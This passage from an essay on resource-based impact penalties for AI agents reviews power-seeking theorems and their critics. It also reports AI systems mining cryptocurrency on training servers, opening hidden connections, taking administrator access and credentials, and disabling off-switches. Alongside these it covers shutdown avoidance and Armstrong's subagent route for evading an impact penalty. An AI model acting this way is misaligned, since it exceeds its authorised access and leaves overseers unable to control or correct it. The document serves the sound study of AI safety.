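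Theorem 2 also requires that extra resources would raise the score. If an agent with a bounded task can already reach the top score with what it has, no plan scores more than u, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will take anything. But agents in this model have no uncertainty. A real agent that can't be quite sure of its success has a small reason to take more resources, as the broom did to fetch another bucket.

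### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe in which the only resource is energy. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

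Suppose people live in region h, which contains 1010, and the agent gives h a weight of zero. Region g contains 0000 and has a weight of 1. If the agent leaves h alone, it can score at most 2, by burning two bits of g to flip the other two. If it burns all four bits of h, it can flip all of g and score 4.

In general, the agent burns all but at most one of the bits in h whenever the other regions start with at least m zeros between them and the agent cares about all of those regions. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a best plan leaves two bits of h unburned.

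- If a 0 remains somewhere else, the agent could burn one of the two bits and flip that 0, which improves the score.
- If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside h, because h has supplied at most m − 2 units of energy and there were at least m zeros to deal with. It could have burned one of the spare bits of h instead and kept the outside bit. If the outside bit was a 0, it could have burned the other spare bit to flip it.

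Either way, the original plan wasn't the best. The exception for one bit comes from ties. If g had five zeros, the agent could burn the fifth zero instead of the last bit of h and still score 4. If g had only one zero, the agent would need one unit of energy and would have no reason to burn the rest of h. The agent strips h because the task can use everything in h.

The agent still changes h when h has a higher weight. It turns h's 0s into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0, so people who wanted 1010 might get 1111. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that designers choose the weights and would naturally give a high one to the region with people in it, so that resources would flow into h. He adds that an agent that cares nothing for people will unsurprisingly treat them badly, just as he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them every morning.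 Both points are fair, but the weight determines only how much h matters to the agent and gives it no information about the residents' preference for 1010.

Thorstad also lists changes that would make an agent less willing to strip one region for the sake of another, such as a bound on its utility or an aversion to risk. A resource penalty would be another. If the penalty subtracted points for each unit of energy used, the agent would burn a bit of h only when the bit it flipped elsewhere was worth more than the penalty. At more than 1 point per unit, it would leave both h and g alone, since flipping any bit takes energy.

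An energy meter would also measure the damage to h exactly, because each unit of energy from h means one destroyed bit. But this depends on a rule that Benson-Tilsen and Soares built into their universe and that the real world lacks. Every change to a bit either yields or uses one unit of energy, so the agent can't wreck a whole region with a single unit.

In the model, the agent leaves a region alone only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields, even when energy is plentiful elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent trades with people only as long as trade gets it more than force would. Both conclusions assume that the agent always has a use for more resources. Some critics had argued instead that a powerful agent would ignore people because it could find far more energy elsewhere,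 or that it would prefer to trade with them.

### Power as average attainable utility

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power in a way that is very close to AUP, but with an average over a whole distribution of goals in place of a short list:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V_R(s, γ) is the agent's attainable utility for goal R in situation s, where each reward counts γ times as much as the one before. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

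Suppose each goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent is stuck with one state's reward, which averages 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1). Going from one option to two adds 0.17, while going from ten to twenty adds only 0.04. Even if every extra dollar bought one more option, power would not be proportional to dollars.

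Suppose the agent is at a junction where it can go left to a single final state, such as shutdown, or right to either of two others. There are six ways to assign any three different rewards to these states. The state on the left gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the states on the right gets it in the other four. An agent that cares about the long run should therefore go right under most assignments.

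Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one choice leaves an agent with options that include a copy of those left by another, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards across states favour the first choice as favour the second. The first choice also tends to give the agent more power. Since shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

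These theorems are about options, and extending them to resources is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suspect that optimal agents that care enough about the future tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of everyone else. This is plausible because money gives people more options. But they also show that seeking power is not always the best way to achieve a goal. Power is an average over goals, so a state can be powerful because it is much better for a few goals, even though another route is slightly better for most.

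The theorems also assume an optimal agent in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can see. In his dissertation, Turner relaxes the assumption of optimality and finds similar tendencies in a wide range of decision-making procedures, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. The share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

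Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting states in the first place. He imagines that the junction also leads to Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it only counts sheep. Dreamland offers more options than any of the alternatives, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can easily make dangerous agents harmless by adding a Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

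He also argues that we can learn little about a particular agent from the share of rearranged goals that favour an action. For example, he prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Swapping the values he places on those two actions would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way.

Dreamland is also a problem for attainable utility preservation (AUP). If the auxiliary goals assign random rewards to individual states, AUP treats a million ways of counting sheep as a large amount of attainable utility. A measure of resource consumption would count only the electricity used.

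### From power to harm

An agent can gain power without harming anyone, but Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture tries to explain why power gain and harm would often go together. According to the conjecture, the optimal plans for goals that conflict with ours tend to be catastrophic because those plans gain the agent power. A catastrophe here is an event, such as an asteroid strike, that destroys many agents' ability to get what they want. The harm comes from competition. If someone takes over your farm and hires guards, they gain the use of the land and you lose it, whatever either of you wanted it for.

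The conjecture allows for exceptions, since an agent could mismanage a power grid and set off a war without gaining anything from it. The claim that catastrophes caused by agents come mostly from power-seeking is also easy to confuse with the much stronger claim that most goals in conflict with ours lead to catastrophe. The weaker claim is nearly enough to justify a resource penalty. If agents mostly cause disasters by gaining power, and mostly gain power through resources, then a penalty on resources would discourage most disasters, although not those like the power-grid example.

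Nobody has proved either reading. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when, or even whether, one agent's power-seeking tends to disempower others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives an example in which it doesn't. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power comes at least partly at the expense of others.

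Agents compete for resources more directly than for power in general, because fuel burned by one agent is unavailable to others, while an agent can gain knowledge without reducing anyone else's. This favours metering resources, at least where the worry is that other people will have too little.

### Useful to have, or rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow separates Bostrom's claim that resources would be useful to have from his claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway.

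Gallow gives an agent random desires and asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and having more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources. Having more choices may coincide with having more resources in a particular case, but more choices also take longer to consider and may make other people resentful.

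In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the delivery. This example is close to the limited tasks that resource penalties are meant for.

Thorstad adds that arguments for catastrophe require agents that pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and an agent could find power useful while stopping far short of that. He wants his salary, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He expects language models to have similar scruples, since they understand a good deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence of how a model will act, because the coding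 agent that emptied a user's file would probably also have agreed, if asked, that destroying people's work is wrong.

Tarsney partly answers both critics. Gallow objected that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that such results still matter, because an agent that finds power useful may also make sacrifices or take risks to get it. He also thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

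The objections from Gallow and Thorstad mainly concern how much a resource penalty would need to restrain an agent. An agent that only wants to deliver milk will hardly be affected by one. The case for using resources as a proxy for impact depends instead on the claim that they are useful to have, which Gallow finds plausible for at least some items on Bostrom's list. But *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that convergence arguments require an account of what it means for something to promote a goal, and raising the probability of achieving the goal is only one candidate.

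### Ranking situations by power

Tarsney compares four definitions of what it means for one situation to give an agent more power than another situation does. He represents each situation by the set of lotteries the agent could bring about in it, where a lottery assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and he considers an agent with a randomly chosen utility function.

| A situation gives more power if its set of lotteries… | A random agent… |
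|---|---|
| contains all of the other situation's lotteries and some more | is more likely to choose it |
| extends beyond the other's in every direction | chooses it with probability 1 |
| contains a relabelled copy of the other's and some more | is at least as likely to choose it |
| extends beyond a relabelled copy of the other's in every direction | is more likely to choose it |

A relabelled copy swaps some outcomes for others, such as control over the weather in Paris for the same control over the weather in Rome.

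Money, energy and compute would satisfy the definition in the second row if they made an agent better at achieving every possible goal. Tarsney calls this connection "more tenuous" than those for survival and information, because it requires considerable idealization. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival adds options. Free information never removes options, because the agent can ignore it. But an extra thousand dollars doesn't help with some goals, and most real choices open some options by closing others. Information therefore fits the theory better than money does, even though measures of resource consumption may barely register it.

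Tarsney also proves that, without further assumptions about agents' goals, no complete ranking of situations can predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In situation A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In situation B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

- An agent that is happy with every outcome but one (utility 1 for three outcomes, 0 for the fourth) can expect 1 in A and 5/6 in B.
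- An agent that wants only one outcome (utility 1 for that outcome, 0 for the rest) can expect 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B.

The situation a random agent is likelier to prefer depends on the mix of goals among agents. A resource total always ranks the situation with more resources higher, so it can't rank power correctly for every mix, and neither can any other single number. AUP's penalty is also a single number, but the designer can choose the mix of goals used to calculate it.

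The problem matters less for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power. Almost any agent would rather be able to bring about nearly anything than be able to do less, so Tarsney expects convergence to be most predictive for these agents. An agent trying to fill a theatre is in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other attractive options. Tarsney thinks convergence may predict relatively little in such a world.

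### What the theorems license

The theorems support the claim that if an agent gets more of something that unlocks actions, and everything else stays the same, it can do at least as much as before. This is a good reason to expect large holdings to go with power, and to be suspicious of an agent that finishes a small job with a large bank balance.

The theorems concern what an agent has, so they are not a reason to expect impact to be proportional to the resources an agent uses. Under plan D for the theatre, the agent spends $200 and keeps nearly all the options its credit line gives it. An agent that spends $50,000 of its own money on a pointless calculation has a measured resource use 250 times as high, but it probably has fewer options than when it started.

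More resources can bring more options, but a powerful act may still require hardly any. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent does need extra resources for any action it couldn't take before, but only because the model defines a resource as whatever unlocks the action. A stolen password would therefore count as a resource, while a meter would record only the fraction of a second of computing it took to enter it.

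## Charging for acquisition or for consumption

Even when a meter can count a resource accurately, the designer still has to decide which amount to charge for. An agent can take resources in, use them up, or simply have them. These amounts fit together like the deposits, withdrawals and balance of a bank account:

holdings tomorrow = holdings today + acquisition − consumption

A resource penalty could charge for any of the three, and the agent's incentives would be quite different in each case.

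### Three charges for the theatre agent

Suppose the agent with four plans for filling a theatre starts with $1,000 from its employer.

| Plan | Acquisition | Consumption | Final holdings | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Posters and adverts | $0 | $300 | $700 | 2 |
| B. Heavy simulation | $0 | $450 | $550 | 1 |
| C. False warning about a rival | $0 | $1 | $999 | 40 |
| D. $50,000 credit line | $50,000 | $200 | $50,800 | 60 |

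A charge for consumption is lowest for plan C and second lowest for plan D. In D, the agent is charged for the $200 it spends but not for the $49,800 of credit left over, and the charge would be the same if the credit line were $50 million. Hoarding adds nothing to the charge, so an agent that can't be quite sure $200 is enough has a slight reason to hoard.

A charge for acquisition rules out D, because at 0.001 points per dollar the agent loses 50 points for the credit line, and filling the theatre earns at most 1. But A, B and C incur no charge, so the agent has no reason to be careful with the money it already has. It would spend the whole $1,000 to make a full house very slightly more likely. This hardly matters when the endowment is small, but an agent that starts out in charge of a warehouse or a data centre could use up a great deal.

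A charge for final holdings ranks the plans B, A, C, D, which matches the order of their impact only by accident. B comes first because it gets rid of the most money. A fifth plan, in which the agent buys $300 of posters and then runs $700 of meaningless computation, would leave nothing in the account and rank ahead of the other four. Buying the posters and giving $700 to a stranger would rank just as well.

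The designer could remove this incentive by charging only for holdings above the original $1,000. Then A, B and C would incur no charge and D would incur a very large one. But the agent could still obtain the $50,000, use it as leverage all week and get rid of it on Saturday night, just before the reading. A daily rent on holdings would charge for this, although the rent on a million dollars held for one minute would be only as much as the rent on $694 held for a day. If the designer is worried about power, it is probably better to charge for the highest level that holdings reach during the job, which is just as easy to read from a log.

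Over a whole job, total acquisition minus total consumption equals the change in holdings. An agent that starts with nothing, obtains only what it needs and uses all of it therefore pays the same whether the charge is for acquisition or for consumption. The two charges differ only because of what the agent had at the start and what it has left at the end. (Charging for both covers both gaps, but then the agent pays twice for every dollar that it obtains and spends.)

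The theorems about power concern what an agent has, which favours charging for acquisition or peak holdings. Scarcity mostly favours this too, because a tonne of fuel in the agent's tank is unavailable to everyone else whether or not the agent burns it, though other people might get it back if it doesn't. Charging for acquisition therefore looks better for an agent with a small budget and a bounded task, but consumption matters more for an agent that manages a large existing stock.

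### Credit, rentals, gifts and subagents

These accounts are simple for a battery but harder for most of what a present-day agent would handle.

Borrowing adds as much debt as cash, so a $50,000 loan leaves the agent's net worth unchanged. An unused credit line doesn't appear in the bank balance. A charge based on net worth or on the bank balance would miss plan D. To catch it, the designer has to count all the money the agent could spend, including the credit limit, without subtracting debt.

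Renting a thousand processors for an hour and renting one processor for a thousand hours (about six weeks) both come to a thousand processor-hours, but only the first would let an agent run a thousand copies of itself at once. Rented hours lapse whether or not the agent uses them, so acquisition and consumption are equal once the rental ends. Here too, the peak number of processors is a better measure of power than total acquisition or total consumption.

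If a stranger sends the agent $5,000 that it never asked for, a charge for consumption does not apply to the gift. A charge for acquisition does, which penalizes the agent for someone else's decision and gives it a reason to refuse gifts or discourage donors in advance. Exempting unrequested gifts would give the agent a reason to hint that it wants them. The designer could charge only for gifts that would not have arrived if the agent had done nothing, but that requires a baseline, and one of the main advantages of metering was that it didn't need one.

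Giving resources away adds another term to the account:

holdings tomorrow = holdings today + acquisition − consumption − transfers to others

If the agent gives fuel away, the recipient can still burn it. Money is harder to handle because spending it doesn't use it up. The printer who made the posters, for example, now has the $300. A charge for consuming money is therefore a charge for transferring it, and the meter can't distinguish a purchase from a gift or a bribe. It's simplest to charge for all of them at the same rate.

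Subagents are the hardest case. An agent that moves $49,800 to a program it has written has almost nothing left in its own account, but the program can still spend the money on the agent's goal. Accountants handle the same problem in companies by adding the subsidiaries' accounts to the parent's. A designer could likewise charge the agent for everything it and its subagents hold. This should work when the operator's own system starts and logs every subagent, but it works less well when the agent has hired a contractor or copied itself to a machine the operator doesn't know about.

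### Penalizing only gains

The designer of an impact penalty has the same choice. The original form of attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes both losses and gains, so it resembles a charge on any change in holdings. In 2020 Turner proposed a version that penalizes only gains and measures them by the agent's own goal instead of a list of auxiliary goals.

Let R be the task reward and V_R(s) the most that the agent could attain for R from situation s. Write s_a for the situation after action a and s_∅ for the situation after doing nothing. The revised penalty is

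λ × max(V_R(s_a) − V_R(s_∅), 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

Where outcomes are uncertain, V_R(s_a) and V_R(s_∅) are averages. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already optimal and the agent does nothing.

Turner switched to measuring the agent's own goal, R, because agents want power in order to do better at their own goals, and a clever one might gain it without improving its scores on the auxiliary goals. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and keeps its score at the old level whenever the agent pursues that goal. The agent could then gain any amount of power without raising its measured score. This fails when the measured goal is R, because holding down the score for R would stop the agent from getting what it wants.

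The other changes follow from this one. Rewards the agent collects immediately don't count, since otherwise it would be penalized for doing its job. Losses don't count either, because Turner wanted the agent to be free to follow cautious plans and finish one-off jobs. A cautious plan often gives up some of the reward the agent could have had, and finishing a one-off job uses up the chance to be rewarded for it.

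The new denominator is what the agent loses by wasting one step. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each unit of energy it puts into a single flash of a lamp, and each step of delay takes 5% off the score. It has ten units and could spend a step connecting a second battery with ten more. Its best plan is to connect the battery and then flash the lamp, for 0.95 × 20 = 19 points. After connecting, it can attain 20. After doing nothing, it can still attain 19, because it could connect the battery one step later. Doubling its energy supply therefore raises its attainable utility by only 1.

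The 2019 scale divides by 18.05, which is what the robot could attain after wasting a step, so the penalty would be only about a twentieth of λ. Turner's new scale divides by 19 − 18.05 = 0.95, so the penalty is 1.05λ. If λ is above 8.55, the robot does better by flashing at once with the ten units it already has.

Flashing incurs no penalty, since it only lowers what the robot can attain afterwards. But draining the battery into the ground incurs none either. Like a charge for acquisition, the revised AUP therefore lets the agent waste its endowment without penalty.

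Turner tested the new formula on the small grid where an agent can disable its own off-switch. The original version, learning by trial and error, disabled the switch for values of λ up to 1, while the revised version did so only for values up to 0.125. The revised version also incurred no penalty for finishing the level, whereas the original lost about λ because it could attain nothing more once the level ended. The results are encouraging, but they come from a single grid, and Turner left open whether the formula would produce mild behaviour in richer settings.

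Krakovna objected that this version can't prevent side effects even in principle. She imagined an AI designing new viruses in a laboratory. If it let one escape and caused a pandemic, it would incur no penalty, because it would be no better at designing viruses than before, yet it would incur a penalty for reading biology textbooks. She also expected the task reward and the penalty to oppose each other so directly that the agent would either do nothing or maximize the reward, depending on λ.

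Turner accepted that the revised version was unsuitable for problems like SafeLife, the game where AUP had protected green cells. He had designed it for superintelligent agents, which he assumed would do most of their damage by gaining power. The pandemic example directly challenges that assumption, and it applies equally to a charge for acquisition, because the escaped virus adds nothing to the agent's holdings.

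Another critic doubted that "optimize the goal without becoming more able to optimize it" means anything definite. Turner offered the example of a factory manager who has to make a lot of paperclips this month but will lose his job if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The critic asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel that produces fewer defects. With a charge for acquisition, the manager would at least be charged a definite amount for each action, such as the price of the new steel or the cost of the extra labour. But we couldn't tell from these amounts whether he had gained power.

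### Armstrong's subagent

Stuart Armstrong found a way for an agent to avoid the revised penalty. Suppose the agent needs N steps to build a powerful subagent that will pursue R. If the agent works without a break, it finishes at step N, and the subagent holds the agent still for one step, as programmed, before pursuing R. If the agent takes one step off, it finishes at step N + 1, and the subagent starts pursuing R immediately. The subagent starts at the same time in both cases. At every stage, the agent can therefore attain as much by doing nothing for a step as by continuing to build, so the penalty for continuing is zero.

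Once the subagent exists, it can restrict its maker so tightly that every action the maker takes is equivalent to doing nothing. The penalty then stays at zero no matter what the subagent acquires.

Armstrong traced the problem to the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast. In one version of the problem, Armstrong replaced the subagent with a rock. Turner basically agreed, and came to think it somewhat more likely than not that there is no clean fix.

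The objection works because AUP compares each action with doing nothing from the same moment, and the subagent's power appears on both sides of the comparison. A running total of resources doesn't depend on such a comparison. If the subagent buys a thousand processors, the combined total for it and its maker rises by a thousand, regardless of what the maker could have attained by waiting. Metering has this advantage only if it covers the subagent.

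### What language-model agents have acquired

The arguments so far assume an agent that optimizes the objective its designer wrote down. Turner now thinks this assumption is misleading for trained neural networks, because training rewards shape a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. A charge for acquisition in the training reward might therefore produce an agent that dislikes acquiring things, or one that has learned to avoid it only in certain settings. Whether today's agents acquire resources that nobody asked them to get is largely an empirical question.

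The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) RepliBench tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 11 of the 20 evaluations the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were better at obtaining money and compute than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

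The tasks were simplified versions of real ones, and the best models have improved a lot since then. But the tests measure ability, so they don't show that a model would seek money or compute without being told to.

The best-known case of unrequested acquisition comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper about training a coding agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network. When the violations kept recurring, they compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had used processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency and, in another instance, had opened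 a hidden connection from the cloud to an outside computer. The prompts mentioned neither mining nor such connections, and the tasks didn't require them.

*Let It Flow* describes the events as instrumental side effects of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" may be too strong, since the mining did nothing for the task. Without a count of the episodes or a record of where the coins went, the events are weak evidence that the agent mined to get money for some further purpose, but better evidence that training can produce unintended acquisition.

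The case also shows that a charge depends on what is measured and how. The operator had already paid for the processors, so a charge for newly acquired compute would have been zero. The machines were supposed to be busy anyway, so a charge for consumption would have caught the mining only if the meter recorded processor time for each job. A charge for money acquired would have applied to the coins if the designer had thought to include cryptocurrency.

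Several cases from 2026 involve access more than money or compute. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, reports that agents gained administrator access to the company's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. Like the stolen password, these credentials are resources that would not appear on a bill. AISI (2026) disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, but did not describe this as an attempt to gather resources.

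### OpenAI's written rules

Some developers address acquisition by training their models to follow written rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids models from adopting goals of their own, such as accumulating compute, data, credentials or other resources. A model may consider such goals only as a means of following its instructions.

Under a separate rule, an agent with a long or complicated task must agree with the user on the scope of the work, including acceptable side effects such as the money and time the agent may spend. OpenAI suggests keeping the scope in a structured record, with a field for the maximum cost. In one example, the assistant asks a user to confirm a total budget of $4,000 before it books a trip to London. The agent also needs explicit authorization for a list of high-risk activities, which includes acquiring resources and creating subagents.

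OpenAI therefore lets the agent spend resources up to a limit but requires it to get permission to acquire more. That seems sensible for an agent that starts with access to a user's travel account, because a ban on acquisition alone would leave it free to empty the account. The rules also treat subagents much as combined accounts would. An agent that delegates work must ensure that its subagents, and any subagents they use, keep to the same scope and obey any order to stop.

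Unlike a penalty, these rules can't be outweighed by a sufficiently valuable task. They also depend on the model's judgement about what counts as acquiring a resource, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the document. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but none of the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns acquiring resources.

### Making extra resources worth less

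Instead of charging an agent for resources, a developer could try to make it care less about having a lot of them. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to have diminishing utility in resources, whatever else they turn out to want. The ideal they suggest is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Their running example uses α = 0.01. The first $100 then raises utility by 0.63, while going from $1,000 to $1,100 raises it by about 0.00003. An agent like this prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

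Their aim is to make it cheap to pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. Suppose an AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it practically unlimited wealth and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. Utility can't exceed 1, so rebelling is worth 0.5. Suppose it also thinks that, if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Cooperating is worth more when

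0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which works out at x > 100 × ln 51, or a little over $393. At the same odds, an AI that valued every dollar equally would want about 98% of everything it could win by rebelling. If it were nearly certain of winning, though, no payment would be enough unless it were even more certain of being paid.

The paper says it might be better to build AIs that don't care about acquiring resources at all, but that developers probably can't. Resources help with almost any goal, and many training tasks require an AI to obtain some, so training is likely to reinforce the habit of acquiring them. The paper therefore favors shaping the drive over trying to remove it. If this is right, a resource penalty faces the same difficulty, because the task reward and the penalty would push training in opposite directions.

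Diminishing utility does little to prevent hoarding. Once the AI in the example has $1,000, another dollar is worth less than half a millionth of a point to it, but it would still take that dollar if doing so were free and safe. Forethought also defines wealth as net worth plus expected future payments. A line of credit adds nothing to net worth, so this utility function gives the theatre agent no reason to turn down the $50,000. Diminishing utility and a charge for acquisition could complement each other, since a tiny charge is enough to stop an agent that gains almost nothing from another dollar.

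An AI that is too risk-averse may prefer a small, likely gain from stealing to a larger, less certain gain from cooperating. Forethought describes an AI that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01, it cooperates. If it were more risk-averse, with α above about 0.07, it would steal the $10, because it would value $10 at more than half as much as any larger sum. Charging it for the stolen money might not stop it unless the price per dollar were very high.

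Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train this disposition into four open-weight language models. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the formula, and trained each model to respond as it would if given the description. The training used 960 open-ended situations, without the menu of numbered gambles used in the test. One test question gives the model an imaginary bank balance of $70,000 and two gambles, each with some risk of losing all of it. The gamble that fits the formula has an average gain of about $14,000, and the other has an average gain of about $679,000.

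The trained models became much more risk-averse. On the two Gemma models, the preference carried over strongly from money to hours of processor time. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best version of each Qwen model chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the test's format. The Gemma models did not show that advantage, and the larger one became too cautious, turning down gambles that the formula favours. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over only partly to astronomically high ones.

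The tests used imaginary money, so they show what the models choose when given explicit options, not whether they would leave spare processors alone during a long job. The training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

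## Cheap actions with large effects

Whether a designer penalises acquisition, consumption or holdings, the total covers only resources that the agent itself acquires, uses or holds. An action can also release resources that other people have stored. In an invented example, a dam operator uses one kilowatt-hour of electricity to run the motor that opens a floodgate. If the reservoir holds ten million tonnes of water, on average 50 metres above the valley floor, the falling water releases about 1.4 million kilowatt-hours. The motor would use the same amount of electricity if the reservoir were almost empty.

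A reservoir's gate acts as an amplifier because a small input controls a large flow from a separate supply. People similarly store money and authority, which a signature or an order can release.

Suppose a designer could prove that no action the agent can take has more than g units of impact per dollar. An agent that never plans to spend more than 1/μ would then have an impact of at most g/μ. Such a g exists in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe, where every change to a bit moves one unit of energy. In the real world, g depends on how many resources other people have stored within the agent's reach, and they can store more without changing what the agent spends. So no single g holds for all agents, although a particular agent may have a low one. For example, a program that can only choose chess moves can't do much harm on any budget.

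Plan C for the theatre, the $1 false warning about a rival venue, has 6,000 times as much impact per dollar as the posters. Raising μ doesn't help, because the false warning is the cheapest of the four plans whatever μ is. The agent would stop choosing the warning only if μ were above 1 point per dollar, and the agent would give up on the posters at a much lower μ.

### Persuading people

People control most of the world's money and labour, and a conversation can redirect some of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade competitively or professionally, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

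In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the shift in agreement relative to the shift after a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Shift (points) |
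|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. A charge for tokens would therefore create the right incentive, since shorter replies persuade less. But a whole conversation costs so little to generate that the charge would have to be enormous to matter.

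The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and a typical conversation took ten minutes, so each extra 6.6p took roughly £23 of a canvasser's time. The AI cost much less and had three times the effect, but the £1 bonus capped what anyone could raise, so these figures don't measure what fundraising returns.

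Across its 1,528 conversations, the AI persuaded participants to donate about £325 that they would otherwise have kept. The money went straight from the donors to the charity, so none of it entered the AI's accounts. A charge on what the AI acquired would have been zero, and a charge on what it consumed would have covered only the tokens. Such charges would also miss volunteer labour. If the theatre agent persuades forty volunteers to hand out leaflets for a day, they supply forty days of work and pay their own bus fares, but the agent's log contains only some messages.

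When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. This fading limits plans that need lasting support more than plans that need people to act once, since the charity keeps the original donations.

### The price of attention

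In experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of persuading American voters who are not paid to do so. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, and 55 did. Running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation, bringing the total to $3.68 each. In their survey experiments, a conversation had a lasting effect on about one person in twenty, so they estimated a cost of $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to chat lowered the estimate to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants, lowered it to $48.

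They estimated that YouTube advertisements cost $100 per voter, but the comparison with the chatbot is shaky. They assumed that an advertisement has only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked, and they made no such reduction for the chatbot. With the experts' median guess of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per voter.

Nearly all of the $3.68 goes to buying attention, so a resource meter would record it. At these prices, an agent whose penalty limits it to $1,000 could persuade only 14 to 21 voters. A resource penalty could therefore limit mass persuasion by an agent that starts without an audience.

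An agent that already has an audience pays only for running the model. If each conversation costs $0.05 and one in twenty succeeds, persuading a voter costs $1, so the agent could persuade a thousand voters on the same budget. *Tailored Truths* (2025) puts the cost of debating a whole town of up to 50,000 people at around $50, assuming that all of them can be approached online. This figure excludes the cost of reaching them, which is the larger expense.

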